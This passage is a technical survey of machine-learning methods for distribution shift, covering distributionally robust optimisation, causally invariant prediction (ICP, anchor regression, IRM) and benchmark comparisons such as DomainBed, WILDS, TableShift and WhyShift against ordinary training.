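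They tested the method on renewable-energy prediction, with electricity data from other regions and years as targets. Its mean squared error averaged 0.016 across the shifted data sets, compared with 0.029 for KL sets, 0.034 for Wasserstein sets and 0.045 for ordinary training. This is a large improvement, but only on one kind of task. The convergence guarantee is only local, and a generator trained on source data may never produce the kind of input found in a new environment.

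## Causally invariant prediction

Divergence and Wasserstein sets limit the size of a shift, but usually not which variables it affects. Causal methods instead assume that some parts of the process that generates the data stay fixed, and let the other parts change without limit.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In a graph for skin cancer, one arrow might run from sun exposure to the disease and another from the disease to the look of a mole. The direct causes of a variable are its parents. A structural equation gives each variable as a function of its parents and an independent noise term:

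$$V_i\leftarrow f_i(\text{parents of }V_i,\;N_i).$$

An intervention produces a new environment by replacing one or more of these equations and leaving the others unchanged. For example, a new camera changes how moles look in photographs but not how sun exposure leads to cancer.

Take the graph $X_1\to Y\to X_2$, in which the label $Y$ has one cause and one effect. The joint distribution has one factor per equation:

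$$P(x_1,y,x_2)=P(x_1)\,P(y\mid x_1)\,P(x_2\mid y).$$

An intervention on $X_1$ replaces the factor $P(x_1)$, and an intervention on $X_2$ replaces $P(x_2\mid y)$. Neither affects $P(y\mid x_1)$. A model that uses both features, however, learns

$$P(y\mid x_1,x_2)\propto P(y\mid x_1)\,P(x_2\mid y),$$

and this changes when $P(x_2\mid y)$ does. An intervention on $X_2$ is therefore a concept shift for a model that uses both features, but no shift at all for one that uses only $X_1$. In larger graphs too, $P(Y\mid\text{parents of }Y)$ survives every intervention that leaves $Y$'s own equation alone.

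### What the causal predictor gives up

Ignoring $X_2$ has a price. Let

$$Y=X_1+N_Y,\qquad X_2=sY+N_2,$$

where $X_1$, $N_Y$ and $N_2$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and $s$ can differ between environments. The causal predictor is $X_1$. Its squared error is 1, the variance of $N_Y$, whatever the value of $s$.

A model trained at $s=1$ can do better. There, $X_2-X_1=N_Y+N_2$, so half of this difference is the best linear estimate of $N_Y$. Adding it to $X_1$ gives the predictor $(X_1+X_2)/2$, which has an error of 0.5. In an environment with a different $s$, its error is

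$$\tfrac14\big[(1-s)^2+(2-s)^2+1\big].$$

| Value of $s$ | 3 | 2 | 1 (training) | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of $(X_1+X_2)/2$ | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.50 | 3.50 |
| Error of $X_1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two-feature predictor outperforms the causal predictor when $s$ is between about 0.38 and 2.62, so the spurious feature still helps if the effect halves or doubles in strength. A developer who expects either no change or a full reversal to $s=-1$ should choose the causal predictor only if the probability of reversal is more than one in six.

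### The best worst case over unlimited interventions

For the case where the developer cannot limit the interventions, *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) considers all environments that interventions can produce without changing the expected value of $Y$ given its parents. The paper states that three properties of a predictor are equivalent: it is invariant across all these environments, it has the lowest possible worst-case risk over them, and it uses only the parents of $Y$ to predict the expected value of $Y$ given those parents.

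The example shows why. Suppose a linear predictor gives $X_2$ any weight at all. An intervention can set $X_2$ to a million, or to any larger number, so the worst-case squared error is infinite. A predictor $f$ that uses only $X_1$ has the error

$$\mathrm{Var}(N_Y)+\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X_1)-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_1])^2\big].$$

An intervention on $X_1$ can concentrate the distribution of $X_1$ where $f$ differs most from $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_1]$. The worst-case error is therefore lowest when $f$ equals $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_1]$ everywhere.

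Causal prediction is thus a form of DRO. Its ambiguity set contains every distribution that the permitted interventions can produce, so it allows arbitrarily large shifts in some directions and none in others. The result also explains why the causal predictor may underperform in practice, since most real shifts are far milder than the worst one in the set.

Group DRO over the training environments selects a different predictor. If the data come from $s=1$ and $s=2$, then $(X_1+X_2)/2$ has an error of 0.5 in both environments. No predictor can do better at $s=1$, so Group DRO selects this one and keeps the spurious feature. Group DRO protects only against mixtures of the training environments, so there is no reason to expect this predictor to do well at $s=-1$.

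### What has to hold

In his thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) requires assumptions about shift to be approximately true in real problems and strong enough for a suitable algorithm to benefit from them. The causal assumptions are certainly strong enough, but it is harder to establish whether they are true.

The mechanism that produces $Y$ must stay the same. Arjovsky and colleagues let the variance of the mechanism's noise change within a finite range, but not the expected value of $Y$ given its parents. A bank that changes its definition of default breaks this assumption.

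The data must also record all the causes of $Y$. If one is missing, $P(Y\mid X)$ can change even when every mechanism is stable, as in the earlier example of an unrecorded variable. Some features may still be usable. Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Policy Learning*, study systems that choose an action and receive a reward, such as a program that recommends drug doses. In one of their graphs, a hidden variable affects both the reward and a feature $X_1$, and $X_1$ also depends on the environment. The distribution of the hidden variable given $X_1$ then differs between environments, so no set of features that includes $X_1$ is invariant. Another feature, $X_2$, is invariant on its own. They point out that invariance matters in their setting only because of hidden variables. None of their features is an effect of the reward, so if the data recorded every variable, the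 reward would depend on the features and the action in the same way in every environment.

The model must be flexible enough to represent the mechanism. Suppose that $Y=X^2$, where $X$ has mean 0 and a variance that differs between environments. $X$ is the only cause of $Y$, but Arjovsky and colleagues note that the only invariant *linear* rule predicts 0 for every input.

Finally, a developer who does not know the causal graph needs training environments that differ in informative ways, and a record of which environment each example came from. Shuffling the pooled data, a standard step in preparing data sets, destroys that record.

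### Invariant causal prediction

The oldest of the methods described here looks for the causes by testing. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, reverse the usual argument: since a causal model predicts equally well in every environment, models that do so are candidates for being causal. For linear models, invariant causal prediction (ICP) works as follows:

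1. Take every subset of the features, including the empty one, and regress $Y$ on it.
2. Test whether the coefficients and the distribution of the residuals are the same in all environments. Reject the subset if they are not.
3. Return the features that all the accepted subsets have in common.

If each test wrongly rejects an invariant subset at most 5% of the time, the accepted subsets include the true set of parents with probability at least 95%. When they do, their intersection contains only parents of $Y$. So with probability at least 95%, every feature that ICP returns is a cause of $Y$.

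ICP is not guaranteed to find all the causes, or any of them. In the worked example with data from $s=1$ and $s=2$, the best coefficients for $(X_1,X_2)$ change from $(0.5,0.5)$ to $(0.2,0.4)$, so ICP rejects the pair. It also rejects $X_2$ alone and accepts $X_1$ alone. But $Y$ has the same distribution in both environments, so ICP accepts the empty set too, and the intersection of the accepted sets is empty. To identify $X_1$ as a cause, the developer would need an environment in which the distribution of $X_1$ also differs.

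Predicting $Y$ from only some of its causes can be dangerous. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which $Y$ has two causes, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and two effects, $X_3$ and $X_4$. The two source environments differ only in $X_1$. Every subset that contains $X_1$ passes the test, so ICP returns $X_1$ alone. This is a true cause, but when $X_2$ shifts in the target, a model that uses only $X_1$ misses the resulting change in $Y$, and its error has no upper limit. Kostin and colleagues add that in practice ICP often returns nothing, or only a few of the causes. ICP is also hard to use with many features, because the number of subsets doubles with each additional feature.

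### Anchor regression

Unlimited interventions are a pessimistic assumption, and *Anchor regression* (2018) replaces them with bounded ones. An anchor $A$ is a recorded variable, such as the environment, that drives the differences in the data. For a linear model with residual $r=Y-\beta^\top X$, the method minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\mathbb{E}[r\mid A])^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[r\mid A])^2\big].$$

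When the anchor is the environment, the first term measures the spread of the residuals within environments, and the second penalises a nonzero average residual in any environment. With $\gamma=1$, the sum is the ordinary squared error.

Suppose the environments differ by amounts added to the variables. Making these shifts $\sqrt\gamma$ times as large multiplies each environment's average residual by $\sqrt\gamma$ and the square of that average by $\gamma$. The objective is therefore the worst-case squared error over additive shifts in the directions seen in training, up to $\sqrt\gamma$ times as strong.

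If $s$ stays at 1 in the worked example, but $X_2$ is raised by 1 in one environment and lowered by 1 in another, anchor regression gives $X_2$ a weight of $1/(2+\gamma)$ and $X_1$ the rest. Ordinary regression gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.33. Protection against shifts twice as large ($\gamma=4$) lowers it to 0.17, and protection against shifts ten times as large lowers it to 0.01. As $\gamma$ grows, the predictor approaches the causal one. Unlike ICP, anchor regression can retain a feature that is only mildly unstable. It does not protect against a change in $s$, because that alters a coefficient instead of adding a shift.

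### Invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation

ICP and anchor regression need features that mean something individually. A single pixel is neither a cause nor an effect of the label in any useful sense. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, therefore learns the features. It looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input such that one and the same classifier $w$ on top of it is the best classifier in every training environment:

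$$\min_{\Phi,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every }e.$$

For squared loss and cross-entropy, the constraint requires $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\Phi(X)]$ to be the same function in all environments, at least for feature values that occur in more than one of them. The noise around this expectation may differ between environments, whereas ICP does not allow this because it compares residuals.

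This is a two-level problem, because checking the constraint means solving a separate minimisation for each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, avoids the inner problems. A rescaling of $w$ can always move into $\Phi$, so IRMv1 fixes $w$ at the number 1 and lets $\Phi$ produce the prediction itself. It then penalises each environment in which a different multiplier would reduce the loss:

$$\min_\Phi\ \sum_e\Big[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\Big(\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\Big)^2\Big].$$

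In the worked example, the predictor $(X_1+X_2)/2$ is optimal at $s=1$, so it incurs no penalty there. At $s=2$, multiplying it by 0.71 would improve it, so the derivative is not zero, and a large $\lambda$ rules the predictor out.

Risk extrapolation, which David Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, is simpler still. As Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe it, the method penalises the variance of the risks across environments:

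$$\min_f\ \sum_e R_e(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(R_e(f)\big).$$

A predictor with equal risks across environments is not necessarily causal. With data from $s=1$ and $s=2$, the two-feature predictor has an error of 0.5 in both environments, so its variance penalty is zero and a heavily penalised search selects it. Adding a third environment at $s=0$, where its error is 1.5, would make $X_1$ the best choice among predictors with equal risks. The search can also reject the causal predictor when the noise in $Y$ differs between environments, because that predictor then has unequal risks and is penalised.

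### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on a problem they built from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. They labelled each picture by whether its digit was below 5, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that a model using only the digit's shape could be right at most 75% of the time. They then coloured the digits red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of pictures in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which reused the design, lists 30,000 pictures for each training environment and 10,000 for the test environment.

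| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

ERM relied mainly on colour. IRM largely ignored it, although the training data did not identify which feature was spurious, and its accuracy came within about 6 percentage points of that of a network trained on greyscale images. The result prompted much follow-up work.

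The experiment is narrow evidence. Colour predicted the label better than shape did in both training environments, and then its relationship to the label reversed completely, which is the case most favourable to an invariant method. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that methods which match the distribution of features within each class could in principle solve the problem equally well, because the mix of digits never changes. They also expect ERM to have a good chance of success when people label the data by looking at the input, and think invariance has more to offer for tasks such as predicting a biopsy result from an X-ray.

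### Too few environments

Two environments were enough for Colored MNIST, but not for the worked example. Suppose the data come from $s=1$ and $s=2$ and the noise is normally distributed. The predictor $(X_2-X_1)/2$ then has errors of 1.5 and 0.5. In both environments the expected value of $Y$ given this predictor equals the predictor itself, so it satisfies IRM's constraint. Its total error of 2 is the same as that of the causal predictor, $X_1$, so IRM's objective does not favor either one. At $s=-1$, however, the error of $(X_2-X_1)/2$ is 6.5. Data from any third value of $s$ would rule it out.

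Rosenfeld and colleagues found how many environments IRM needs in a more general model. In their model, the label $y=\pm1$ produces invariant features, whose distribution given the label is the same in every environment, and $d_e$ environmental features. Given the label, the environmental features are normal with mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ vary between environments. The input is a function of both kinds of features. If that function is linear and data are unlimited, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor if and only if the number of environments exceeds $d_e$.

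With fewer environments, IRM can combine environmental features into one that only appears invariant. For a feature with class means $\pm m$ and variance $v$, the best linear classifier has the coefficient $2m/v$. If a direction $p$ of length 1 satisfies $p^\top\mu_e=c\,\sigma_e^2$ with the same constant $c$ in every training environment, the combined feature has the coefficient $2c$ in all of them. This condition gives one equation per environment in $d_e$ unknowns, so a solution exists whenever there are at most $d_e$ environments and their means are linearly independent. Adding the combined feature also lowers the training risk, so the IRM objective favors including it. Photographs may differ in hundreds of aspects of background and lighting, but a developer rarely has hundreds of separate environments.

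In the non-linear case, more environments do not help in the same way. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features near the training environments, where almost all the training data lie, and behaves like ERM everywhere else. Its IRMv1 penalty shrinks exponentially as $d_e$ grows. In a target environment far enough from all the training environments, it makes the same predictions as ERM on nearly every input, and if the environmental correlations also reverse strongly enough, it is wrong more than about 97% of the time. The construction also works for risk extrapolation and several other variants. A good score on these objectives therefore guarantees little about distant environments, though the result does not prove that training a real network leads to such a predictor, and on Colored MNIST training evidently did not.

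### The gap between IRM and its practical version

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a separate fault, this one in the practical penalty. They reduced Colored MNIST to two binary features, shape and colour, each of which agrees with the label in a certain share of cases. With the original percentages, the practical version finds the invariant predictor. Then they made shape the more reliable feature, wrong in 10% of cases, while colour was wrong in 20% and 25% of cases in the two training environments and 90% in the test environment. The table gives half the mean squared error, computed from the exact distributions, so there is no sampling error. "Linear IRM" restricts $w$ to a multiplier, as IRMv1 does.

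| Predictor | Training, colour 20% wrong | Training, colour 25% wrong | Test, colour 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM as defined | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predict 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Linear IRM did worse than ERM in the situation it is meant for because the multiplier test checks only whether scaling all the predictions up or down would help. A predictor can pass this test while being overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others, in proportions that differ between environments. Full invariance requires the predictions to be right at every value of $\Phi$. Kamath and colleagues prove that the problem can persist even with infinitely many environments.

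The damage in this example is to confidence rather than accuracy, because all three trained predictors use the shape to choose a class and so are each right 90% of the time in the test. Kamath and colleagues also explain that the constraint in IRM as originally defined is fragile, since a predictor that is invariant in the population may not look invariant in a finite sample.

Some responses narrowed the claims for IRM. Kamath and colleagues cite an argument by Kartik Ahuja and others that IRM can beat ERM only if the environments' inputs overlap substantially. Other responses changed the objective. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes a "reciprocal twin" of IRM and compares the two methods on variants of Colored MNIST, training each with two procedures. With the better procedure, the new method had a test loss of 0.29 on one variant, against 0.47 for IRM, 0.73 for ERM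 and 0.24 for an ideal reference model. On another variant the gain was small, from 0.69 to 0.64, where 0.69 is the loss of a model that always gives each class a probability of 0.5. These tests use the same kind of synthetic problem that IRM was designed for, so they don't show whether the new objective helps on natural shifts.

### With a few labelled target examples

All these methods try to choose a predictor without any target labels. Kostin and colleagues ask how much causal knowledge helps a developer who has a few target labels. They study linear regression with plentiful source data and $n$ labelled target examples. They represent causal knowledge as a list of feature subsets that might be invariant, and train one candidate model on the source data for each subset.

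Their earlier example shows why the choice should depend on the target. In it, $Y$ is the sum of $X_1$, $X_2$ and noise, and its effects $X_3$ and $X_4$ each equal $Y$ plus noise. In the target, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ each undergo an additive shift of size $t$, while the mechanism of $X_4$ stays the same.

| Features used | Target error | At $t=1$ | At $t=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two causes | $1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
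| The causes and the stable effect $X_4$ | $1/2$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | $1/3+t^2/9$ | 0.44 | 1.33 |

The strictly causal model is never the best. An effect whose mechanism is stable carries useful information, and leaving it out doubles the error. For shifts up to $t=\sqrt{3/2}\approx1.22$, the model that includes the unstable effect $X_3$ has the lowest error.

A few labels can identify the right candidate if the candidates differ enough. The procedure splits the target examples into two halves and fits an ordinary regression to the first. It discards every candidate whose predictions are too far from the regression's, and if none is left, it returns the regression. This protects against doing much worse than a developer who ignored the source. With the second half, it combines the remaining candidates into an aggregate, discards those too far from the aggregate, and repeats both steps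 until there are no more to discard.

The critical quantity is the margin, meaning the difference in target error between the best candidate and the others. When the best candidate is close to optimal, a margin of order

$$\frac{\log(\text{number of candidates})}{n}$$

is enough for the procedure to match it. Simply choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the target sample may need a margin of the order of the square root of this quantity. For the 1,024 subsets of ten features and 100 target examples, the two expressions are 0.07 and 0.26, apart from constants. The guarantee also requires $n$ to be at least of order $d\log d$ for $d$ features, so "a few" labels means few relative to the accuracy achieved, not relative to the number of features.

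No method can do much better. Kostin and colleagues prove that when two candidates are separated by a margin $\Delta$ and there are fewer than about $1/\Delta$ target examples, every algorithm has excess error of at least $\Delta/8$ with some fixed probability, even with unlimited source data. It remains open whether the dependence on the logarithm of the number of candidates is also unavoidable.

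Causal knowledge therefore helps most when the shift is large. In linear models with additive shifts, the error of a non-invariant candidate generally grows with $t^2$, which widens the margin. In the example, the margin between the full model and the best invariant one is 0.83 at $t=3$ but 0.08 at $t=1.5$, so the smaller shift needs about ten times as many labels. Simulations with four and eight target examples are consistent with this. At small and large shifts, the procedure did well even without causal knowledge, when all 16 subsets were candidates. At medium shifts, four examples were too few to remove the bad candidates, and longer candidate lists generally led to larger errors.

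With real data, invariance tests may not narrow down the candidate subsets of predictors. When Kostin and colleagues tried to predict the activity of one gene from nine others, the tests accepted no subset, probably because many unmeasured variables affect the genes. They had to use all 512 subsets as candidates, which amounts to having no causal knowledge.

### When the label's own mechanism changes

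All the methods so far rely on a stable mechanism for $Y$. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, drop that assumption and rely on stable *effects* of $Y$ instead. Their method requires unlabelled inputs from the target but no target labels.

Suppose that $Y$ is 0 or 1, and that $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$ and $X_1$ whose mechanism does not change. Let $g_1(x)$ and $g_0(x)$ be the average of $X_2$ for cases with $X_1=x$ in each class. Labelled source data supply both. In the target,

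$$\mathbb{E}_Q[X_2\mid x]=g_1(x)\,Q(Y=1\mid x)+g_0(x)\,\big(1-Q(Y=1\mid x)\big).$$

The left-hand side requires no labels, so the equation can be solved for the unknown probability:

$$Q(Y=1\mid x)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[X_2\mid x]-g_0(x)}{g_1(x)-g_0(x)}.$$

Suppose that, among customers with a given record, those about to leave call the helpline five times on average and the others once. If target customers with this record average two calls, a quarter of them are about to leave, whatever the share was in the source. Lipton and colleagues use the same equation to estimate the prevalence of pneumonia in a whole population. Here it applies separately at each $x$, so it can track a change in $P(Y\mid X_1)$ as well as in $P(Y)$.

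Goddard and Xiang call this partial invariance, because one part of the formula comes from the source and the other adapts to the target. With $L$ classes, the method needs $L-1$ stable effects that respond differently to the classes, unless the developer assumes a particular form for the class probabilities. To find the stable effects, the algorithm searches over combinations of features for a low estimated target error and penalises effects whose average residual differs between training environments. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. An effect that was stable in training can also change in the target.

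In simulations with two classes, the method averaged about 95% accuracy, compared with about 45% for an ordinary neural network and about 50% for stabilised regression, which is related to ICP. The simulations kept the mechanisms that produce $Y$'s effects fixed and reversed the influence of $Y$'s causes, so they met the new method's assumptions and violated those of the other two.

Goddard and Xiang also used measurements from a light tunnel, a tabletop optical device with a known causal graph. The task was to predict which of three levels a lamp's green component was set to, and the environments differed in the range of settings. The neural-network version of the method did best whichever environment was the target, while ordinary classifiers averaged at most about 50%. Because the experimenters set the lamp directly, this change is close to label shift. Simpler corrections exist for label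 shift, but the comparison did not include them.

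## Robust methods against ordinary training on natural shifts

Robust and invariant methods have succeeded most clearly on shifts that researchers built themselves, such as the coloured digits and the birds against mismatched backgrounds. A natural shift arises when a model moves to a new hospital, state, school or camera, and is not designed to fit a method's assumptions. Since 2020, several large benchmarks have compared these methods with carefully tuned ERM on natural shifts, and ERM has usually done about as well.

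### Image benchmarks and the choice of settings

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation, but had tested them with different networks, data and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common testbed, DomainBed. Its first version covered nine methods and seven image data sets. Two of these data sets are variants of MNIST with artificial domains, and the other five contain pictures from different real sources. PACS, for instance, has paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used each domain in turn as the unseen target and tried 20 random settings for every method and target. They repeated the whole study three times, which meant training 45,900 networks.

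Picking the best of 20 networks requires an assumption about the target, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete if it comes without a rule for choosing its settings. They compared three rules. The simplest picks the network with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains, which assumes that the target resembles them. The second leaves out one training domain at a time and scores each setting on the missing domain. The third uses accuracy on the target itself, which would be cheating in a real comparison but indicates how much a better choice could improve accuracy.

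The table gives average accuracy under the first and third rules. The natural-domain columns average the five data sets not based on MNIST. The CORAL method gives the learned features the same mean and covariance in every domain.

| Method | Colored MNIST, chosen on training domains | Colored MNIST, chosen on target | Natural domains, chosen on training domains | Natural domains, chosen on target |
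|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0% | 58.5% | 63.8% | 65.3% |
| Group DRO | 52.0% | 61.2% | 61.8% | 63.9% |
| IRM | 51.8% | 70.2% | 62.5% | 63.2% |
| CORAL | 51.7% | 57.6% | 64.1% | 65.6% |

On natural domains, Group DRO and IRM did worse than ERM under both rules. Most of Group DRO's deficit came from DomainNet, where it scored 33.7% and ERM scored 41.2%. Across all seven data sets, none of the other eight methods beat ERM's average by more than a point under any of the three rules.

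The Colored MNIST columns show that IRM's best-known success depends heavily on how its settings are chosen. IRM was far ahead of ERM when the settings were chosen using the target, but no better when they were chosen using the training domains. Networks that rely on colour score well on held-out data from the training domains, so a developer who selects by that score tends to reject the settings at which IRM works. The figures differ from those in the original experiment because the columns average over three targets.

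ERM also beat the best published results on four data sets, including PACS, where it reached 85.7% against 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger network, careful tuning and heavy data augmentation (randomly cropping, flipping or recolouring the training pictures). A network trained on randomly recoloured pictures can't rely much on colour, so augmentation can remove a spurious feature if the developer happens to pick the right alteration. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz add that methods outside their testbed might improve with the same techniques.

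WILDS, which Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues released at the end of 2020, collects shifts from real applications, such as tissue slides from new hospitals and wildlife photographs from new camera traps. Ordinary training gave substantially lower accuracy out of distribution than in distribution on every data set, and the existing robust methods they tried did not close the gap.

Results are better for some kinds of subpopulation shift, in which the groups stay the same but their shares change. *Change is Hard*, a 2023 benchmark by Yuzhe Yang and colleagues, compared 20 methods on 12 data sets of images, text and medical records. The methods improved accuracy on the worst group when there was a spurious correlation or a rare class, but not when some attribute was rare or missing in training. Choosing the model with the best accuracy on its worst *class* worked surprisingly well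 and required no group labels. This fits with what Idrissi and colleagues found, that group information matters most for choosing between trained models.

### Tabular data

Boosted trees are the usual baseline for tabular data. They add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are widely used versions. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows on Trees* (2022), Gardner, Popović and Schmidt compared boosted trees with robust and fairness-enhancing methods, using more than 340,000 model configurations on eight data sets. The trees performed well across subgroups, even compared with methods designed for that purpose.

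Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) then turned to shifts between training and deployment. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* assembles 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from medicine, finance, education and public policy, each with a natural split, such as by region, insurance type or school. They tuned 19 methods with 100 trials each and chose the settings on held-out source data. The tuned trees lost between 1.3 percentage points of accuracy, when predicting income in a new region, and 34.5 points, when predicting whether a pupil in a new school will answer the next question correctly.

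No method consistently beat the trees on the target data. Several robust and domain-generalisation methods had a smaller gap between source and target accuracy, but mainly because they were less accurate on the source. Suppose an ordinary model is 85% accurate on the source and 80% on the target, while a robust model is 82% accurate on the source and 80% on the target. A benchmark that reports only the gap would rank the robust model higher, even though it is no more accurate on the target.

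Gardner and colleagues included only tasks on which well-tuned ordinary models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy, which if anything should have favoured the robust methods. But all the DRO models were plain neural networks and the strongest baselines were trees, so the type of model may explain part of the difference. In a preliminary test, combining robust training with newer tabular networks did not change the overall result.

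The size of the gap correlated with the change in the label's overall frequency, at about 0.7, but had no clear relation to the paper's measures of covariate and concept shift. Methods designed for changes in label frequency still did not remove the gap, and they often lowered accuracy on both source and target data.

These splits all divide the data by place or by type of person or institution. In *TABRED*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2025) point out that change over time is common in industrial data but under-represented in tabular benchmarks, so less is known about how robust methods perform under gradual drift than after a move to a new place.

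### What kind of shift causes the large losses

In the WhyShift benchmark, Liu and colleagues classify each shift before comparing methods on it. They argue that earlier tabular benchmarks contained mostly mild changes in $P(Y\mid X)$. In popular data sets such as Adult and COMPAS, they trained a model on the largest demographic group, tested it on the smallest, and compared its error with that of the best model for the smallest group. The difference was small, so a robust method could gain little on those benchmarks.

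The 2023 conference version of WhyShift uses five data sets, three from the American census survey and two from traffic records. For each pair of source and target, Liu and colleagues used DISDE, the decomposition described earlier, to split the best XGBoost model's loss of accuracy into an $X$ part and a $Y\mid X$ part. The table shows the seven pairs they studied most closely. All are natural shifts except the one from younger to older people, which they created by oversampling younger people in the source and older people in the target.

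| Task | Source and target | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to Y given X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe road accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income above $50,000 | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |
| Income above $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
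| Recent change of address | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

Among 169 pairs with a loss of more than 8 points, changes in $P(Y\mid X)$ were the main cause in 80% by one of the paper's counts and 87% by another. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, later applied the same decomposition to 7,650 pairs of American states and again found mostly $Y\mid X$ shifts. Both studies rely heavily on the same census data, so the pattern may not hold as strongly in medicine or finance.

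This seems to conflict with TableShift, where the gap followed changes in the label's frequency, but some of the same changes may appear in both benchmarks under different names. Gardner and colleagues use "label shift" for any change in $P(Y)$, whatever its cause, and DISDE would tend to assign even a pure label shift to the $Y\mid X$ part. The benchmarks also split their data differently. TableShift's largest gaps came from splits such as credit-risk level and disability status, where the two populations probably differ greatly in how common the outcome is.

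### Model class and tuning matter more than the ambiguity set

In the conference version, Liu and colleagues compared 22 methods on the seven pairs. They tried 200 configurations of each method per pair and chose among them using held-out source data. The DRO methods did well on three pairs (Mississippi to Hawaii, New York to Bogotá, and younger to older) and worse on the others. Tree ensembles had competitive accuracy on six of the seven targets, but their accuracy dropped as much from source to target as that of other models, so their advantage on the target probably came from fitting the source better. Methods that rebalance groups or enforce fairness did about as well as the XGBoost model they were built on.

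*Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, the August 2025 revision of the same paper by Wang, Liu and colleagues, expands the benchmark to eight data sets, 172 pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. It again finds that $Y\mid X$ shifts are the most common kind and that robust methods do no better than ordinary ones. It also examines why DRO disappoints, and finds that the type of model and the way of choosing its settings affected performance more than the ambiguity set or its radius.

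Hongseok Namkoong, a co-author of the paper, describes an analysis of about 10,000 DRO models in his talk *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*. The analysis related performance on target states to model type, the distance and radius that define the ambiguity set, the validation rule and the share of $Y\mid X$ shift. Using trees made the largest difference. The ambiguity set helped with one outcome but not with another, and DRO was unreliable even when performance was measured by accuracy in the worst state.

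The likely reason is that the worst-case distribution does not resemble any real target. Namkoong's group trained a DRO model on Californian data and found that its worst-case distribution did not match the data from actual states. For the public-insurance task, they then trained LightGBM and XGBoost on the worst-case distribution from a KL set. Accuracy in the worst of 50 states improved, but overall accuracy across the states dropped a lot. A developer who cares only about the worst state might accept this tradeoff, but few would accept it for a model used in all the states.

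A narrower ambiguity set could in principle avoid the problem. Between Nebraska and Louisiana, the relation between income and insurance coverage shifts the most, so a developer could allow only that relation to change. Namkoong's group tried sets restricted to a few variables, and the results depended heavily on which variables they chose. To choose them well, a developer must already know something about the shift.

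The developer also seldom knows the size of a natural shift, which makes the radius hard to choose. Li and colleagues' case for DRO depends on that size, and they leave open how to extend their guidance to settings such as medical imaging. Namkoong still considers DRO useful when a short description captures the real shift, as with fairness across demographic groups. The results on Waterbirds and CelebA fit this view, since the groups at test time were the ones named in training.

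Invariant methods have done no better on these tabular datasets. IRM and risk extrapolation were among the methods that failed to beat the tree-based models in TableShift, and *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) reports similarly disappointing results for causal feature sets.

### What a few target labels can do

The earlier example of an unrecorded variable shows why target labels can work when robust methods fail. The table lists how often each possible prediction is right for that example's input.

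| Prediction | Right in the source | Right in the target | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 42% | 42% |
| 0 | 28% | 58% | 28% |

A method that guards against the worse of the two distributions predicts 1, as ERM does, and is wrong for most target cases. Having the true target in the ambiguity set does not help here, because no single prediction suits both populations. With 32 labelled target cases at this input, taking the majority label would give the right prediction about four times in five, and with 100 cases about 95% of the time.

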